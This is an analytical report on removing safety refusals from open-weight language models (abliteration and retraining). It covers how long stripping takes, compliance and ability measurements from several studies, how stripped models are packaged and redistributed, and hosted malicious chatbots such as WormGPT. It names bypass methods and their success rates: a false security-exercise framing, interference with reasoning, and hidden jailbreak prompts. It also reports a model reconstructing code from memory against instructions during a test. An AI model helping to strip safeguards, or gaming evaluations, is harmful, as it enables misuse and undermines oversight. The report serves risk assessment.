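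Unfamiliar designs cause a different kind of delay. The gpt-oss models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network process each piece of text. Morris told VentureBeat that the standard training software often crashed on this design and supported only certain ways of training, so he wrote part of the software himself. Young notes that even if the software runs, a change of design can weaken an edit, because part of the pattern the producer tried to remove may still pass through the model. Later parts of a model may also partly compensate for an edit.

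Newer models might also be harder to strip because developers have become better at training them to refuse. The creator of a recent editing method claimed that the older technique increasingly fails on new models. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer models, giving each the same limited number of attempts. With the older family of methods, the share of refusals that the newer model kept ranged from 1 percentage point lower than its predecessor's to 37 points higher. With the recent method, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher.

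Young concludes that removal has not become uniformly harder, since the outcome depended on the pair of models, the method and the effort allowed. Only one increase in difficulty was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs, and it occurred with the older methods on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. The models in the study had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, so the result does not show whether the same is true of a model the size of Kimi K3. A persistent producer could also make more attempts than Young's rules allowed.

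Sources differ on whether size itself makes refusals harder to remove. Hadley writes that the difficulty rises with size and that the outcome at the frontier is uncertain. Young cites a study of 24 open models in which susceptibility depended on the individual model, above all on its safety training and design, and not on its size. Hardware could explain much of the difference, because a producer who needs a dozen expensive processors for every attempt will make fewer attempts and may give up after the first failure.

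These costs matter less to a business than to a hobbyist. The company offering GLM-5.3 can recover the cost of its machines from customers, and it has a commercial reason to remove refusals from each strong new model soon after release.

### How much removal adds to the wait

A skilled person with a suitable computer can now remove the refusals from a moderate-sized model of familiar design in ten minutes to a few hours, at almost no cost beyond the machine. An unfamiliar design may take days of debugging, and the largest models also require access to a server that few individuals own. A skilled person doesn't have to wait for anyone else to do this, but would often save effort by downloading a version someone else has already made.

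An unskilled person pays nothing for the removal and only has to wait until someone publishes a working stripped version. Such versions already exist for widely used older models. WXXI News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. For a new model of moderate size, the dated cases suggest a wait of up to two weeks, and possibly only hours. AISI estimates that GLM-5.2, an open model, trails closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so two more weeks would lengthen the wait for a capability by only about 7 to 12 percent.

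For a model as large as Kimi K3, removal may take longer, and an unskilled person would still need someone to host the result.

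## How stripped models behave and what ability they lose

A stripped version that appears within days of a model's release helps unskilled people sooner only if it is about as useful as the original. It may still refuse some requests, give wrong answers more often than the original, or handle single questions well but fail at long tasks. Researchers have measured refusals far more often than accuracy or performance on long tasks, so there is good evidence that stripped models answer requests but much less evidence that their answers are correct.

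### How often stripped models answer

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested 20 stripped models and five unmodified ones with 50 harmful requests. He chose the stripped models from the 8,608 repositories in his survey, favouring large and recent models from different families that could still run on high-end home hardware. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2 percent of the requests and the stripped models with 80.0 percent.

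DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. He avoided the standard test collections because producers may have used them when removing refusals, which would have made their models look more compliant than they are. All but three requests were plain, with no attempt to trick the model into answering.

GPT-5 then sorted each response into one of six categories. A response counted as compliance if it met the request fully or in part, and as non-compliance otherwise, including when it was nonsense or a technical error. To check the method, Sokhansanj graded 300 randomly chosen responses himself. He and GPT-5 agreed on whether the model had complied in 99.7 percent of cases. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, agreement was only 68.3 percent, so studies that use a weaker judge deserve less trust. Sokhansanj was the only human grader, but such a low rate of grading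 errors can't explain a gap between 19 and 80 percent.

Compliance varied a lot between models. One unmodified DeepSeek model complied with 39 percent of requests, while the other four complied with 18 percent or less. Size had no systematic effect on compliance among the stripped models, and one with only 14 billion parameters ranked sixth. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as scripts for fraudulent emails, rose from almost nothing to more than 75 percent. It rose least for requests involving bias. Several of the most compliant models came from producers who had combined abliteration with further training.

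Tech Against Terrorism's 2026 pilot included two stripped models alongside their standard versions. The stripped models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests for help with terrorism. Across all 27 models, 57 percent of responses were full refusals. Another 15 percent included a warning that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. A test that only looks for refusal phrases would count many of those answers as safe.

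The organisation also tried to measure whether the answers were useful. It ran automated web searches to collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time, then graded the difference between those results and the model's answers. Around a third of all responses gave real help beyond what the searches had found.

Tech Against Terrorism included two stripped models in its pilot as a worst case, which is too few to establish a general rate. It regards its figures as lower bounds because the testers asked each question once and never followed up. That is reasonable for models that refuse, but the compliance rate of a model that already complies with everything can't rise. The organisation, which campaigns for public safety testing, also paid for the pilot and graded it itself.

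### Models that rarely refuse as released

Some open-weight models help with harmful work without being stripped first, though how often they do so depends on the kind of request. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sent the model 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. CAISI also gave it ten tasks, each up to 300 turns long, that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and it refused none of them.

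GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, although it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' classifiers running and GLM-5.2 without classifiers, so the comparison reflects what a user would encounter in practice but doesn't isolate the quality of the safety training. CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail but did not check whether they were correct.

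The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so someone who disguises a request may get past the refusal but receive a vaguer answer. A user of a stripped model can ask plainly and avoid that loss of detail, an advantage that refusal rates alone do not measure.

Kimi K3's safeguards likewise did not stop it from attempting exploits, although UK AISI and CAISI published no refusal rate. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The officially released model refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, according to a commentary in Just Security. Its author wants the United States to weaken Chinese AI developers, but CAISI ran the tests.

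Much of this willingness exists because security professionals write exploits to test their own systems, and a model that refused all such work would be of little use to them. An attacker can send the same request without stating a purpose. Making refusals harder to remove would not delay misuse for these tasks, because the models already comply with the requests.

### What an edit costs in ability

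Sokhansanj concluded that models can be made to comply without losing ability. His evidence was that only 2.6 percent of the stripped models' responses were nonsense and 0.6 percent were errors. The models could therefore still write coherent text, but he did not test their knowledge or reasoning, so his evidence does not show whether the text was correct.

An independent tester measured ability more directly, using an abliterated version of Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Users had downloaded that version about 216,000 times, so it is a fair example of what an ordinary person would find. It scored 83.8 percent on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as medicine, history and mathematics. The original scored 84.4 percent, and the tester thought a difference this small might be noise.

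The loss was larger on TruthfulQA, which consists of questions whose popular answer is false. The score fell from 40.3 to 34.5 percent under one scoring method and from 58.3 to 51.4 percent under another. The researchers who described abliteration in 2024 also saw a larger drop on this test than on others. The tester offered two explanations, both untested. TruthfulQA may cover subjects close to those that models refuse, or the edit may make a model more agreeable and so more likely to repeat a common belief.

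The producer of the Qwen version calls it a crude proof of concept, so some of the lost ability may be due to poor workmanship. The tester did not make a more careful edit of the same model, which would have shown how much of the loss was due to this.

Refusals have to be removed carefully because the pattern that produces them is not fully separate from the rest of what a model does. A weak edit leaves refusals in place, while one that is too strong, or that changes the wrong parts, also alters the answers to ordinary questions. A careful producer tries many variations, measures both refusals and ability after each, and keeps the version that loses the least ability, whereas a careless one may stop as soon as the model answers a few test questions. Retraining carries a similar risk, since poor examples can teach a model to write poor answers. Automated tools do much of the search for a good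 edit, which should bring an amateur's results closer to an expert's.

A stripped model would usually give more correct answers to harmful requests than the original, even if it were noticeably less accurate. Suppose the original answers 19 percent of harmful requests and gets 80 percent of those answers right, while the stripped version answers 80 percent and gets 70 percent right. Per 100 requests, the original gives about 15 correct answers and the stripped version gives 56. These accuracy figures are invented, and the loss of accuracy may be greater on harmful subjects than on exam questions, but it would have to be very large to make the original more useful.

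The advantage disappears if the original model rarely refuses. GLM-5.2 rarely refuses to help with exploit development, so a crude edit gains the user nothing there and may make the model less capable.

### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compares a much more powerful model, GLM-5.3, before and after its safety training was removed. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A company was offering a stripped version by early September, so the first removal took about five weeks at most.

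As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* puts its refusal rate at more than 90 percent before its safety training was removed and 3 percent afterwards. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* gives the altered model's refusal rates on three standard collections of harmful requests as about 3, 2 and 12 percent. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash refused more often after removal, at 14 percent.

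The altered model lost little ability. ITmedia reports that its scores on science tests matched the original's and that some of its cyber scores fell by only a few percent. The work took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost about $4,400. DonanımHaber adds that the researchers had never used abliteration before. But they were professional AI researchers with a budget, so a hobbyist's first attempt may not match what they achieved with a careful edit.

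Losing a few percent of a model's ability matters less than the choice of model. In one test, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected users. In another, GLM-5.3 took control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, against 6 for Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2. An attacker would probably do better with a slightly damaged GLM-5.3 than with an undamaged GLM-5.2.

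Fasano and colleagues write that attackers could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The rate depended on the method. According to ITmedia, falsely claiming to be running a security exercise worked in 64 percent of tests, and interfering with the model's reasoning worked in 92 percent. The 100 percent is for the version with its refusals removed. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on, but users cannot remove Claude's refusals in this way because Anthropic does not publish its weights. That part of the difference comes from how the companies release their models rather than how well they train them.

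Anthropic has an interest in finding that a Chinese open model is both powerful and unsafe. It sells closed models that compete with free ones, has called for regulation and, according to Tom's Hardware, is considering a stock market listing. But it also published results that don't serve that interest, including the near-tie with Mythos Preview and the finding that GLM-5.3 refuses plain requests about as often as Claude. CAISI separately judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, which supports Anthropic's account of its ability. The figures for the stripped version come from Anthropic's own tests and deserve more caution until another group repeats them.

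Z.ai disputes that it released the model carelessly, and argues that small security teams should have access to advanced defensive tools. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training comes with the downloaded weights, and Anthropic removed it.

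### Long tasks

A small loss of accuracy on single questions can become a large one over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step task in about 61 percent of attempts. At 98 percent per step, the completion rate falls to about 36 percent. Real models do recover from some mistakes, so the true effect is probably smaller. Still, a loss that looks like noise on a multiple-choice test could matter to someone who relies on the model to work on its own.

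Leftover refusals add up in the same way. A model that refuses 2 percent of requests is a minor nuisance in a chat, because the user can rephrase the question. If it had the same chance of refusing at each step of a 50-step task, it would stop before the end in most attempts. But many steps of a cyberattack look harmless on their own, and a model is less likely to refuse those.

There is very little direct evidence on how stripped models perform over long tasks. GLM-5.3's cyber scores fell only slightly after stripping, which suggests that a stripped model may stay useful to an attacker, but that result comes from a careful edit of one model. Nobody seems to have tested the popular stripped models made by amateurs in a long simulated attack.

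A stripped model is usually limited more by the original's ability than by damage from the stripping, and it can be expected to match the original at best. GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 of the 32-step simulated attack on average, and GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, although neither needed stripping for this kind of work.

People with some skill can work around these limits by dividing the task between models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* describes an experiment in which researchers used a weak stripped model to write basic malware, then improved it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. The more capable model would have refused to write the first version. An unskilled person would find this harder because they would need to know which parts of the work to give to which model and whether the first result is good enough to build on.

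### Errors that an unskilled user cannot see

A wrong answer from a stripped model is hard to notice, unlike a refusal. It looks much like a right answer because removing refusals also removes many of the warnings and hesitations that might have made a reader doubtful. The pattern on TruthfulQA is particularly bad for beginners, because if an edit makes a model more likely to repeat popular misconceptions, its new mistakes will be the ones they already believe.

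Some errors come from the original model, and stripping doesn't correct them. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, the model partly reconstructed the code from memory in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs the company examined. It sometimes did so even after explicit instructions not to. Help Net Security notes that this could make such tests a poor measure of how well a model finds flaws. A beginner who has seen the model succeed on well-known software may expect the same on an unfamiliar system, where the model has no memorized code to draw on.

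Asking a second model to check the first may catch some mistakes, but two models trained on similar text can make the same error. A beginner often discovers a mistake only when the attempt fails, and may not know which step was wrong.

How much protection the loss of accuracy gives depends on the harm. Anyone can judge whether a fraudulent email sounds convincing, so a slight loss hardly matters to an unskilled fraudster. Software also gives some feedback, because a broken program usually fails at once and the user can return the error message to the model. In laboratory work, a mistake may stay hidden for days, and a beginner has little chance of tracing it to the answer that caused it.

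## Packaging stripped models for ordinary computers

Few unskilled people could use a stripped model in the form its producer uploads, which is usually a set of very large files storing each parameter at 16 bits. Running the model takes some programming, the right software libraries and a graphics processor with enough memory. Other people then compress the model, copy it and connect it to programs that anyone can install. This work matters for misuse only because it makes the model easier to use. It adds nothing to the model's knowledge or skill, and compression may slightly reduce them.

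### From an upload to a chat window

A redistributor, who converts and republishes a stripped model that someone else produced, usually starts by compressing it, or quantizing it, with an existing program. 10a Labs lists five common formats for the compressed model, each suited to particular software or hardware, including one for Apple computers. The user no longer needs an expensive processor or any knowledge of conversion, but still has to pick a file that fits in the computer's memory.

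The redistributor then publishes the copies under another account, and somebody may add the model to a registry, a catalogue that a local runner reads directly. A registry is easier for a beginner than Hugging Face, where they must choose among thousands of similarly named repositories, many with a long list of files. The user picks a name in the registry, and the local runner downloads a suitable file and its settings. Copies in several places also make takedowns less effective, because the model remains available after its producer deletes it.

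The local runner removes the need to write code and can also let other programs on the same computer use the model. From this point on, someone whose only technical skill is installing programs can use a stripped model if it fits on their machine.

Developers can make stripped models even easier to use by building an application around the model, or a bot that answers inside a messaging service. The user of a bot installs nothing, because the bot's operator runs the model on another computer. 10a Labs found 110 code repositories that refer to the messaging service Telegram, and describes such bots as a way for non-technical people to reach stripped models. But a repository holds only the code for a bot, and anywhere from zero to many operators may be running it.

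Nobody appears to have measured how long these steps take after a producer's upload. The largest redistributor uses a partly automated process and accepts public requests, so a popular model probably reaches home users within hours or days. An obscure one may not be packaged until somebody requests it.

Hardly any of these packaging tools exist specifically for stripped models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses Hugging Face's download logs and describes a growing group of intermediaries who compress and adapt other developers' models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, one account that repackages models for a program that runs them locally had 16.4 percent of downloads, compared with 9.6 percent for DeepSeek's own account. People who want a stripped model use the same formats and programs as everyone else, so those tools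 will keep improving regardless of demand for stripped models.

### Who makes the copies

The most detailed description of this supply chain is a study 10a Labs published in September 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, that suggest a stripped model, and collected everything published by 15 prolific producers. This gave them 17,727 candidate repositories. They had GPT-5 sort the candidates into categories and discarded 30.3 percent as false matches.

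The remaining 12,360 repositories comprised 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 models made by merging others, and 178 datasets. There were 2.4 compressed copies per original on average, but they were unevenly spread. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine each, which leaves just under two for each of the other originals. Some originals probably have no compressed copy, and a beginner would struggle to use those. The total of 8,164 also overstates the choice of models, because many copies are the same model in another format.

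The people who produce stripped models and those who redistribute them are mostly different. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 percent of the producers also redistributed models. It saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. Redistributors take what producers have made public.

Production of stripped models is spread widely, with 61 percent of producers publishing only one, but three accounts made 52 percent of all compressed copies. The largest made 36 percent and describes itself as a team. Another, with 11 percent, chose models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", and has since disappeared from Hugging Face. The third, with 4 percent, belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds and claims to belong to the largest account's team. The three accounts may therefore be only two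 independent operations.

This concentration reflects convenience more than scarce skill, so it is less of a weak point than it looks. The conversion programs are public, and roughly a thousand other accounts already use them. If the largest redistributor stopped, somebody else would very likely convert the popular models, though a beginner might wait longer for unpopular ones.

### Applications and the ease of access

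10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications that use stripped models. It narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 that include a stripped model, recommend one or use one by default. General chatbots made up 37 percent of these, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 percent each. It classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, a category that covers hacking, fraud, malware and any content that exploits the lack of refusals. Only nine repositories were dedicated malware generators.

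Developers published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, some months before the automated removal tool almost quadrupled the monthly output of original stripped models. 10a Labs concludes that the number of applications depends on how easy the models are to use rather than how many exist. It links the rise to the maturing registry of one popular local runner.

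The surge in supply began in November 2025, so it cannot have caused a rise that began around the middle of that year. Its later effect is harder to judge because the monthly figures that 10a Labs published for applications end in late 2025.

The evidence that the registry caused the growth is weaker. 10a Labs doesn't say when the registry became easier to use or by how much. Many other things changed in the same months, including the popularity of open models in general. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 leading open models and found that the cumulative total rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. Average monthly downloads rose nearly sevenfold, from roughly 21 million before March 2025 to 142 million over the following year. New applications for stripped models grew about five- or sixfold over a similar period, so they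 may only have kept pace with open models as a whole.

Lambert and Brand may have overstated the general growth, because they removed abnormal spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from the later data. Even half the growth they reported could explain much of the rise in applications.

Better models are another possible cause. Alibaba released its Qwen3 family in April 2025 and OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, and both include models small enough to run on a good home computer. Some developers may have started building local applications because small models had become good enough to justify the work. If so, the limit had been the models' ability, which is the opposite of what 10a Labs infers.

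Some evidence of the registry's influence does not depend on timing. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention the registry, while 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models, which the registry offers as standard, powers 499 applications. Models from the producer whose 192 originals other people copied so often power only 109. Developers evidently prefer whatever is easiest to install, though 10a Labs attributes the first family's success partly to its creator's large output.

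GitHub users can mark a project with a star, a measure of its popularity. The producer's 109 applications are less than 7 percent of the 1,643, but they have more than a third of the stars (4,264 of about 11,600). Easy access seems to explain how many projects developers start better than it explains which ones attract attention.

Nobody checked GPT-5's classification by hand, which adds some doubt. A steady error rate would distort the totals but not the trend. The trend would be wrong if errors became more common over time, for example because newer applications list a stripped model as one option among many. It could also be wrong if developers had deleted more of their 2024 projects than their 2025 ones before the search, because the counts for the early months would then be too low.

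People who publish code on GitHub also have some technical skill. The registry cut a developer's work to a single command, but having to type a command at all may put off a beginner. The applications are also obscure, averaging seven stars each. They matter to beginners only if beginners hear of them and can install them easily, and 10a Labs did not measure either.

The study is therefore good evidence that a shortage of stripped models was not holding developers back by mid-2025. It is only weak evidence that easier access caused the growth. A count of applications that use intact models from the same registry would help show whether it did. If those applications had grown just as fast, the rise would have little to do with stripped models in particular.

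### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of stripped models range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000. One of the counts below is from Lin and colleagues (2025), who studied the use of stripped models in cybercrime. 10a Labs cites their result.

| Source | Count | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Original stripped models on Hugging Face | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
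| 10a Labs | 12,360 | Originals, compressed copies, merged models and datasets | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Repositories of stripped models on Hugging Face | 2025 |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,000 | Models that a machine-learning system identified from a small set of examples | 2025 |
| WXXI News | More than 6,000 | Models that Hugging Face lists as abliterated | 2026 |
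| The automated tool's developer | More than 3,500 | Models made with that tool | May 2026 |

Most of the differences between the counts probably come from definitions. 10a Labs would have reported 11,635 models instead of 3,471 if it had counted each compressed copy as a model. Lambert and Brand exclude such copies when counting adaptations of ordinary models, because repackaging would inflate the figures. Growth cannot explain the differences, because the lowest count of models made by all methods is more recent than two of the higher ones.

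Researchers also have to decide what counts as stripped. A base model, which has been through pre-training but not post-training, has never learned to refuse. 10a Labs includes only models whose safety training someone deliberately removed. A study of all models that rarely refuse would also include base models and the many adaptations that hobbyists build on them for fiction or role play. An unskilled user, though, may not care whether a model lost its refusals or never had any.

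Keyword searches miss stripped models with innocent names and blank descriptions, and wrongly include intact models whose descriptions contain the word "uncensored". 10a Labs did not measure either kind of error. Its total also covers only Hugging Face, leaving out other platforms such as the Chinese site ModelScope.

10a Labs counted everything published over two years, so its total differs from a count of what a platform lists today. The total includes 936 copies that would not appear in a new search because the account that hosted them has disappeared from Hugging Face.

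Trends are more reliable than totals when the counting method stays the same. WXXI News reports a roughly tenfold rise in abliterated models, which is too large to be an accident of counting. Part of the rise may still reflect producers gradually adopting the word "abliterated."

How soon an unskilled person gains access depends on when the first working version of a capable enough model appears in a form that runs on their computer. None of these totals measures that date, and more copies of older models don't change it.

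### What downloads measure

Download figures are a flawed guide to how much a model is used, and repeat downloads by the same person are only one reason. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. Software companies often test their products by downloading a model again after every change. Longpre and colleagues give the example of a widely used server program whose tests keep downloading a small, outdated model that hardly anyone uses.

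Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to download logs that the company does not publish. They counted at most one download per user per day, ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads, and for some comparisons left out downloads of models more than a year old. Nobody has published similarly filtered download counts for stripped models, so the 13 million downloads that the automated tool's developer claims could come from far fewer people.

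Download counts can also understate how many people use a stripped model, and the size of this error is just as hard to estimate because nobody can observe what happens after the download. An operator may download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers. People can also pass files to each other, or fetch a model from a registry that Hugging Face does not run.

Download figures are most misleading for small models, which are also the ones beginners can run. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75 percent of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Some of these downloads come from home users, but automated tests also tend to use small models because they are quick to download. The figures can show roughly which models are popular, but not how many unskilled people use them.

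### What fits on a home computer

Producers concentrate on models that ordinary machines can run. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41 percent of the repositories that 10a Labs identified. At four bits per parameter, their weights take up 1.5 to 4 gigabytes of memory. The operating system and the text of the conversation need memory too, but a laptop with 16 gigabytes can run any model in this range, and one with 8 gigabytes can run most.

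Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, which is about 390 times as much as a compressed model with 8 billion parameters, even though Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 already compressed. The easiest way to run it is on eight of NVIDIA's or AMD's most powerful data-centre processors, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). vLLM, a program for running models on servers, supported Kimi K3's new design on the day the model was released, so the design did not delay anyone who already had such a machine.

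Like gpt-oss, Kimi K3 has a mixture-of-experts design. Its developer, Moonshot AI, reports in *Kimi K3* that the model selects 16 of its 896 specialised parts, called experts, for each token. Only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at any moment, and they would fit into less than 60 gigabytes. But the selection changes from one token to the next, so the computer needs quick access to all the experts. It could read them from an ordinary disk as needed, but answers would be extremely slow.

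Some people have compressed the intact model further. The smallest version in Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, a collection of compressed copies, takes up about 540 gigabytes. That is more than 30 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop, and all but the very largest machines have 512 gigabytes or less. The person who made the copies intends them for large servers, not desktop computers.

Such extreme compression also damages the model. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that makes compression tools, describes a 594-gigabyte version with a "top-1" accuracy of about 78.9 percent, which apparently means that its first choice of next token matches the original model's about four times in five. Many mismatches are harmless because several words can often continue a sentence equally well, but in a long task with exact commands, a single wrong token can spoil a step.

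A stripped version of Kimi K3 would face the same limits, and compressing it would take extra storage. The compressed copies on Hugging Face were made by first converting the published files to eight bits per parameter, which roughly doubles their size to about 3 terabytes. A redistributor therefore needs a large machine even to produce a smaller file. Web services spare users this problem by running the model on their own hardware.

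### How far home hardware trails the frontier

Someone who wants to run a private copy at home has to wait for a small model to become as capable as a large one already is. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that run on a single top gaming card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which costs less than $2,500, matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

In one example from Epoch AI's data, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. It was released on 29 July 2025, just under eight months after OpenAI's o1, which scored 52 and was the leading closed model when it came out on 5 December 2024.

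A DeepSeek model with about 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, scored 42 on the same index in May 2025, nearly matching the 43 that OpenAI's o1-mini had scored the previous September. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so these models may take longer to catch up in practical use than on the index. The warning probably applies most to the smallest models, which have the least room for knowledge that the benchmarks do not test.

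These data end in August 2025, and the delay may have changed since. If the estimate still holds, running a model at home adds two to eight months to the four-month lag that Epoch AI reports for open models of any size. Mozilla's September 2026 results for models that fit on one graphics processor also suggest that a considerable gap remains.

That gap is much longer than the two weeks or less that producers usually need to strip a moderate-sized model. For someone who will use only a home computer, hardware limits therefore cause the longest part of the wait after an open release. Better packaging can shorten the wait only a little, because a model the size of Kimi K3 is still too large for a home computer even after compression has badly damaged it. The wait ends when developers train a small model that is capable enough, so better small models matter more to this user than better tools.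 They matter less to a fraudster who wants convincing emails, because models that already run on a laptop may well be good enough for that.

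## Hosted services that need no technical skill

Hosted services let people use stripped models that are too large to run on home computers. The operator supplies the machines, the model and the interface, so the customer needs only an account and usually a way to pay. According to ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*, GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters, but someone with an old laptop can still use it through a website.

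Some operators rent a closed model instead of running a stripped one, add hidden instructions meant to get past its refusals, and sell the result under another name. The customer may not notice the difference, but the closed model's developer can cut the operator off.

### The criminal chatbots of 2023

WormGPT went on sale on underground forums in July 2023. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes it as one of the first widely recognised malicious chatbots. Its creator claimed to have trained GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on material about malware. GPT-J had no safety training to remove. FraudGPT, a similar service, appeared the same month.

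*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this market. It examined 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 25 that advertised 14 services. It also covered Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where anyone can build a chatbot on top of an existing model. It found 198 chatbots there that, given three tries at a request, produced malicious code that compiled, a readable phishing email or a scam page that opened in a browser. This test was easy to pass, since code can compile and still not do what its author wants.

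The researchers bought seven of the 14 services and got two more as free samples. At least five of the nine relied on OpenAI's models. CodeGPT and MakerGPT supplied prompts for getting around a model's refusals. Only FreedomGPT clearly ran on a stripped open model, a version of Meta's Llama 2. Most of these sellers therefore offered a way around the refusals of a closed model that their customers could already use.

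The services were fragile because they depended on a closed model. By March 2024 only four of the nine still worked, including FreedomGPT. Three had stopped working when OpenAI retired the older models they used, and two when their websites shut down.

Most subscriptions cost between about $65 and $199 a month, and DarkGPT sold 50 messages for $0.78. A ready-made computer worm cost $399 on the same kind of forum. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and forum users complained of similar treatment. Two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency wallets received $28,325 through 84 payments in under two months. These payments are evidence of demand, but some may have come from people who never got access.

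The free chatbots probably reached more people. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots. The researchers reported their findings to both websites in autumn 2023, but 150 of the 198 chatbots were still available in March 2024.

### Stripped models behind ordinary websites

By 2025 stripped open models were running behind many commercial websites. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found these sites by first identifying the models rather than the sellers. They gathered 17,104 candidates from Hugging Face and recorded which models and datasets each one came from. They then labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and the same number as safety-trained, and trained a program to infer the status of the rest from their descriptions and their links to other models and datasets. For example, a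 model retrained on data with every refusal deleted is probably uncensored even if its description does not mention it.

The program identified 11,598 uncensored models, but three-quarters were compressed copies of other models, and some, such as GPT-J, never had safety training. The researchers sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 sampled models, which answered 69 percent on average, compared with 23 percent for 22 safety-trained models. The researchers counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, so the true rates may be lower.

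Lin and colleagues collected 853 web applications from seven online directories and narrowed them to 188 that appeared to offer uncensored text. They could identify the models behind 65 of these, and 52 of the 65 (80 percent) used at least one uncensored open model. Operators who hid their models more carefully may have made different choices, so this share may not hold for the other 123.

Of the 52 applications, 37 offered erotic role play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The most common model, used by 18 applications, was derived from Llama 2 and had 13 billion parameters. A good home computer can run a model of that size, so the applications mostly offered convenience rather than greater ability. Fifteen of the 52 were free.

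One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. It renamed its stripped models, which hid their origin, and offered GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 on the more expensive plans. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts whose owners mentioned paying. This is a minimum, because most customers have no reason to say so.

The researchers also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings involving uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users taught newcomers to build private alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT, and shared scripts for doing so. Such help lowers the skill a beginner needs, but following the instructions is still harder than opening an account on a website. The sample is small, and the search would have missed anything sellers offered in private channels.

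### Three services from 2026

Abliteration.ai openly sells access to stripped models. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes it as a Palo Alto start-up founded in 2025. On 31 August 2026 the company launched a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed, which customers can use in a browser or connect to their own software. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. SC Media reports that customers can add restrictions and that the company was working on preventing violence but had no robust identity checks.

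The company claims that its edit leaves the model's reasoning and coding ability unchanged. Neither outlet reports an independent test, but the claim is plausible because GLM-5.3 lost little ability when Anthropic made its own edit. Neither outlet reports a price.

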